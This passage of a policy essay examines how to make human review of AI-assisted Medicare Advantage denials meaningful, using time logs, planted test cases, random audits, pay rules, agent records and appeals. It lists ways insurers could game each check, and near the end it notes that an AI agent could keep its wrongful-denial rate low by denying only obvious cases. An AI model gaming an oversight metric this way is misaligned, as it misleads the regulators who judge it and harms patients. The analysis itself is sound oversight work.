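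Most American proposals require a person to read the record but don't specify when. In 2023 the American Medical Association (AMA) called for a person to examine patient records before any denial, according to Healio (2023). Indiana's law on downcoding requires a person to review the member's medical record, according to Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026).

There is disagreement, however, about whether AI should work on the file before a human reviews it. NAIRO (2026), the trade association for the companies that decide external appeals, insists that a human make the final decision but would let AI prepare a first synthesis of the file. Mello and colleagues would not allow this in complex cases. NAIRO trusts trained reviewers to question an AI's output, but for denials the experiments support Mello and colleagues. A search tool that finds words in the record without commenting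 on them might save some of the time reviewers would lose by working without a synthesis.

If doctors spent an extra 15 minutes on each of the 4.1 million requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2024, the insurers would need about a million more hours of doctors' time, or roughly 510 full-time doctors. At an assumed $150 an hour, this would cost about $154 million a year, or $5 per member. Requests that the reviewer ends up approving would add to the cost.

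A reviewer in a hurry could enter "deny, not necessary" on every file and then take the reasons from the summary. The locked decisions would all look alike, so a regulator would need to know how long each one took.

### Time and workload limits

The insurer's system logs when a reviewer opens each document, how long the document stays in use and when the reviewer signs. Reviewers may not sign denials in batches, and each has a daily limit on files. The regulator receives the complete list of times, because an average can hide a doctor who signs hundreds of denials in an hour.

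Such a log would have exposed the reported practice at Cigna, since a doctor who spends five minutes on each file can read only 96 in an eight-hour day, far fewer than the nearly 3,000 reported. It would have helped much less at naviHealth, where case managers knew their patients well but had a target to meet.

Airport security has a comparable limit. The EU lets screeners inspect X-ray images of bags for only 20 minutes at a time, although researchers know little about how performance changes over longer periods, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. A newsletter from the Swiss research center CASRA (2018) describes a study in which busy screeners began to miss more prohibited items after 10 minutes. Reading medical records is different work, so neither number is a guide to how many files a doctor can handle.

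Requiring a minimum time per file is less promising. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier laboratory experiments, people who were forced to wait before answering still missed rare targets. A time log can show that a doctor spent too little time on a file to have read it, but it cannot show that the doctor read it well.

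Logging is cheap, and Cigna's scorecards already tracked speed. The limits cost more, because an insurer with too few doctors must hire more, approve more requests or answer late. The easiest way to cheat is to open a record, wait four minutes without reading it and then sign the denial.

### Planted wrong denials

Occasionally, a reviewer receives a file that looks like any other but contains a proposed denial that independent doctors have already judged wrong. The system records whether the reviewer catches the error, and it prevents any letter from going out. An outside body chooses the cases and reports the results. If software is not allowed to propose denials, the test case is a request that the reviewer should approve.

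A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds would miss nearly every planted case, so this test would have detected the reported practice at Cigna within days. It would be less reliable where managers pressure reviewers to deny claims, since a reviewer who suspects a file is a test can approve it and still deny the next real one.

Many airports have tested baggage screeners this way for years. Software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of 1 to 4 percent of bags. Screeners press a button when they notice something suspicious and immediately learn whether it was a test. The feedback matters because real bombs are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost none, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* Medical directors also get little feedback.

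The tests also make targets less rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people find a smaller share of targets when 2 percent of images contain one than when half do. Claims reviewers may likewise catch a smaller share of the software's errors as the software improves and errors become rarer.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) provides the best evidence that planted tests measure real detection ability. It analyzes 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. Screeners who caught more of these images were also more likely to catch weapons and other items that testers tried to smuggle through in bags. But screeners caught only 79 percent of the smuggled items, a lower share than for the planted images. The planted tests were therefore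 useful for ranking screeners but overstated how well they would find actual items in bags.

Buser and colleagues also calculated how many tests it takes to judge one person. About 100 images per screener were enough for a rough comparison. If a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend a more reliable measure, which took 214 images on average. A medical director who reads 60 files a day, 3 percent of them tests, would reach 100 tests in about 11 weeks and 214 in about 24. An insurer could measure its doctors as a group much sooner. If together they caught 60 of 100 planted cases, their true detection rate would probably be between 50 and 70 percent.

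Test cases lose their value if reviewers recognize them. At one airport, screeners considered about a third of the images unrealistic. In the data that Buser and colleagues studied, the share of images that screeners caught rose over the four years, possibly because the screeners had seen some of the images before. The airport replaced at least 10 percent of its images each year.

The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a T among Ls, when only a tenth of the trials contained a T. The students found more Ts when the researchers added 50 trials with feedback, of which either half or all contained a T, depending on the student. In a further experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often the planted trials contained it. Planting denials with a wrong date might therefore make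 reviewers better at checking dates but no better at noticing a missed exception.

Planted cases could also make an insurer's override rate meaningful. They would measure *c*, the share of errors that reviewers catch, and if the outside body plants some correct denials too, *f*, the share of those that reviewers change by mistake. The formula for the override rate then gives *e*, the share of recommended denials that are wrong:

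*e* = (override rate − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

Suppose reviewers change 2 percent of recommendations, catch 50 percent of planted errors and wrongly change 0.5 percent of correct denials. Then *e* is 0.015 / 0.495, or about 3 percent, and about 15 of every 1,000 recommendations become wrongful denials. If real errors are harder to spot than planted ones, the true figure is higher. No organization named here has proposed this calculation, which combines the airport method with the formula for override rates.

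A realistic 60-page medical file takes much longer to prepare than an X-ray image. Outside testers could save time by altering old cases in which an appeal reversed the denial. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* states that the company has supported Britain's airport program for more than 20 years, so an outside contractor can run such tests over the long term. An insurer that ran its own tests could plant errors too obvious to miss, or tell its doctors when to expect them.

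### Independent audits of a random sample

Every year, an outside body draws a random sample from all of an insurer's denials, including those nobody appealed. Doctors with no ties to the insurer decide each case from the records, without seeing the insurer's reasons. The regulator publishes the share of denials that were wrong.

An audit would have shown what share of denials were wrong, a figure missing from the disputes over PxDx, nH Predict and WISeR, though it wouldn't have prevented any particular wrongful denial. CMS checks samples of denials when it audits Medicare Advantage insurers, but it doesn't calculate that share.

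The inspector general's office at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) examined 247 prior authorization denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. In *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), it estimated that 13 percent of such denials were for requests that met Medicare coverage rules, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 8.9 to 19.3 percent.

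The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the method favored insurers. If a doctor agreed with the insurer that care was unnecessary, the denial usually counted as correct. If the doctor disagreed, the denial counted as wrong only if three doctors discussed the case and agreed that the patient needed the care. The doctors also saw only the records the insurers supplied.

In many of the wrongful denials, insurers had applied stricter criteria than Medicare's. One insurer refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years, although Medicare had no such limit. A claims agent could apply a criterion like this flawlessly and still deny care wrongly. The outside doctors must therefore use the actual coverage rules, not the insurer's version of them.

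The number of files an audit needs depends on the expected error rate *p* and the acceptable margin of error *m*. At 95 percent confidence, it is:

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *m*²

To estimate a rate of about 10 percent to within 3 points, the auditors need 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 384 files. The required sample is almost the same size whether the insurer issued 20,000 denials or 4 million. But estimating a rate for each type of care requires a separate sample for each, so the 13 services in WISeR would take about 5,000 files.

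An insurer that makes very few errors can show this with a smaller sample. If 1 percent of its denials were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 300 random files would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. Finding none therefore puts the error rate below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. The auditors would have to be very accurate, because if they wrongly faulted even 2 percent of correct denials, they would report about six errors in 300 files from an insurer that had made none.

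At an assumed $500 per file, 384 files would cost $192,000. That is 64 cents for each of the 300,000 denials that Cigna's doctors reportedly signed in two months.

AHIP, the insurers' trade association, called the HHS inspector general's report misleading because insurers had approved 95 percent of requests in 2018, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). AHIP has a point, since wrongful denials were less than 1 percent of all requests (13 percent of the 5 percent denied). But the inspector general calculated that at the same weekly rate, the 15 insurers would have wrongly denied about 85,000 requests in a year.

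An insurer could improve its score by keeping doubtful cases out of the sample. It might record a denial as a withdrawn request, or as administrative because a document was missing. The sample should therefore include every request that the insurer did not approve in full.

### Pay that does not depend on denials

A reviewer's salary, bonus and evaluation, and a vendor's fee and contract renewal, must not depend on how many requests they deny, how much money the denials save or how soon patients leave a facility.

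This would rule out WISeR's payment formula, which can give a company $2,000 for denying a $10,000 treatment and nothing for approving it. It would also rule out naviHealth's target for the length of patients' stays. Nobody has shown how many wrongful denials either caused, but Medicare's earlier ambulance program cut spending without giving reviewers a share of the savings.

The AMA wants doctors who review AI-informed denials to have no incentive to deny coverage, Henry reports in *AMA adds more to its game plan to fix prior authorization*. A rule covering only those doctors would leave the vendors' incentive in place.

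The alternatives also have problems. A company paid a flat fee per review earns more by reviewing faster, so flat fees need planted cases or audits. A company with no share in the savings has less reason to look for waste and fraud. And the rule cannot remove the insurer's own interest in spending less.

An insurer could avoid the word "denial" by rewarding "guideline adherence" or "forecast accuracy". It could also pay every vendor the same fee and renew only the contract of the vendor that denied the most claims. A regulator would need to see staff evaluations and renewal decisions as well as the contract.

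### A complete record of what the agent did

For every request, the insurer keeps the model version, the instructions the agent received, the documents and search results it retrieved, and everything it wrote. If anyone changes the instructions, the model, the search tool or the coverage policy, the insurer tests the new version before using it on patients.

In the MRI example, the record would show that the agent never retrieved the exception for nerve damage. A similar record would have added little at Cigna, where the list of codes was already written down, but it would have helped the homeowners suing State Farm, who spent more than a year trying to find out what software the company used.

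A good record also lets an insurer find other people affected by the same mistake. HHS OIG found that an insurer's system had assigned a $108 physical therapy claim to the wrong taxpayer number. The insurer then identified 163 other payment requests that the fault might have affected.

The AMA calls for a full review every year and audits after significant changes to a model, its training data or the clinical guidelines. To test a change, an insurer could run the new version on 300 requests that independent doctors agree it should approve. If the new version approves them all, it probably wrongly withholds approval on less than 1 percent of similar requests. The insurer should run each request several times, because a model can give different answers to the same question. It should also add new cases so that nobody can adjust the agent to fit the old ones.

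Storage is cheap, but medical records need strong protection, and a vendor may stop offering the old model that an investigator wants to rerun. The number of systems is a bigger problem. Mello and colleagues point to a large insurer with 1,000 AI tools and say meaningful oversight of that many is unrealistic. The insurer could begin with the tools that affect denials and delays.

An insurer could satisfy the rule on paper by storing millions of pages that nobody reads or by describing a change in the agent's instructions as routine maintenance. Patients' lawyers may read the records more persistently than regulators do. Lawyers at Cohen Ziffer advise policyholders to request AI training data in coverage lawsuits, according to Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling*. But a judge refused to make UnitedHealth hand over nH Predict's source code and data, so a law requiring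 insurers to keep these records should also specify who may see them.

### Specific reasons and an automatic appeal

The denial letter lists the rule the patient did not meet, the deciding fact, the records the reviewer read, the reviewer's name and any part software played. A second clinician, who does not work for the insurer, then reviews the denial unless the patient declines.

The strongest evidence for this rule is that insurers now correct few of their wrongful denials. HHS OIG estimated from its sample that the 15 insurers wrongly denied 1,631 requests in one week and reversed only 343 of them, about one in five, within three months.

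Better denial letters alone would help some patients. Mello and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter of insurers tell providers when they have used AI. Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA adopts new prior authorization reform policies* reports that the AMA wants denial notices to give detailed reasons. The AMA also wants reviewers to give their full name, specialty and national identification number, so that a doctor can challenge the person responsible. But some patients are too ill to act on even an excellent letter, which is the reason to make the appeal automatic.

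Medicare Advantage already sends a denial to an independent reviewer automatically once the insurer has upheld it. Extending this to all 4.1 million denials would cost about $820 million a year, or somewhat under $30 per member, assuming each review costs $200. Regulators could start with the most urgent cases, such as decisions to end a nursing-home stay, and require insurers to keep paying until the reviewer decides. To prevent repeated denials like Gary Bent's, insurers should also have to show that the patient's condition has changed before denying coverage again.

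A language model can easily fill a denial letter with details about the patient, whether or not those details affected the decision. The appeal can also become a formality if the second reviewer starts from the first reviewer's conclusion, so the second reviewer should decide before reading that conclusion.

### Who proposes what

Doctors, insurers, regulators and scholars broadly agree that a person should decide on denials, but they differ over what the person must do.

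In June 2025, the largest insurers pledged that medical professionals would review all clinical denials, according to NAIRO. Their representatives have resisted turning such principles into law. They called a draft model law on AI in claims decisions premature when the National Council of Insurance Legislators considered it in 2025, according to the American Medical Association (AMA). Only one in three doctors in an AMA survey cited by Henry expected the pledges to have a meaningful effect.

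Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation bias, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The EU has postponed the rules for systems like these until December 2, 2027 at the latest, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies. The act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment in health insurance but does not mention private insurers' claims decisions, so Article 14 is mainly useful here as a model.

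| Who | Proposal or rule | What an insurer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| AMA | A qualified doctor with no incentive to deny reviews AI-informed denials; audits after major changes | Have a qualified doctor accept the software's answer |
| Insurers' 2025 pledge | A medical professional reviews every clinical denial | Have the professional spend two seconds on it |
| NAIC | A written AI program, testing, and answers to regulators' questions | Describe human review without measuring it |
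| Mello and colleagues | AI only for simple approvals; no AI summary in complex cases | Attest to this when it isn't true |
| NAIRO | A human decides; case-level records of audit trails and authority to override | Show the reviewer an AI summary first |
| Article 14 | Overseers understand the system and know about automation bias | Train reviewers and never test them |

None of these proposals includes planted cases or a published rate of wrongful denials from a random sample. The case for adding them, and for using the requirements together, is inferred from the airport research and the inspector general's audit. Using them together matters because time logs can reveal a doctor who locks in "deny" on every file, and planted cases can reveal one who leaves the file open without reading it.

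### Objections to stricter oversight

The audit is cheap, but careful reading and automatic appeals could together cost Medicare Advantage plans nearly a billion dollars a year on the assumptions used here. Insurers would pass much of the cost on to employers, members and taxpayers. Applying these requirements to every small claim is hard to justify at that price. Some insurers would stop reviewing cheap treatments, which may be the right result for a $60 test.

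Patients could also wait longer, because a doctor who has to read 60 pages will answer later than one who reads a summary. Automatically approving the clear requests would offset some of the delay, but the WISeR pilot shows the risk of introducing a new review process before the companies are ready.

Fraud is a serious objection to letting software approve but not deny. A dishonest clinic could submit slightly different requests until it learned which ones the program approves, and then send thousands of them. The rule should therefore let software send suspicious claims to an investigator without proposing a medical reason for denial. Reviewers' checks of random approvals would also help by showing how often the software approves care it shouldn't.

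Even honest doctors sometimes order treatments that do more harm than good, so a rule that makes denials harder will hurt some patients. An audit limited to denials would miss this harm and reward an insurer for approving everything. Auditors should also review a sample of approvals, so that they measure wrongful approvals as well as wrongful denials.

The hardest objection is that a well-tested agent might decide better than a tired doctor. HHS OIG also found that 18 percent of denied payment requests met the rules, and it attributed most of the wrongful payment denials in its sample to human error in manual reviews and to faults in processing systems. In the CORA experiment, doctors working with the system were no more accurate than the system alone. If 3 percent of an agent's denials were wrong, compared with 13 percent of doctors' denials, requiring doctors to decide would harm patients.

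The published tests don't show that agents have reached this point, but they didn't include the strongest current models. A regulator could settle the question by having outsiders re-decide a random sample of each group's denials. About 115 denials from each group would usually be enough to distinguish a wrongful denial rate of 3 percent from one of 13 percent, but distinguishing 3 percent from 5 percent would take about 1,500 from each. The regulator would also have to compare wrongful approvals, because an agent could keep its wrongful denial rate low by denying only the most obvious cases.

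If the agent clearly did better on both, a regulator could reasonably let it deny certain kinds of request without a doctor, which no proposal in the table would allow. The regulator should suspend that permission whenever the insurer changes the agent, until the changed agent passes a new test. Patients should keep their right to appeal to a human, because an agent that is wrong in only 3 percent of denials could still be wrong about nearly everyone with a particular rare condition.
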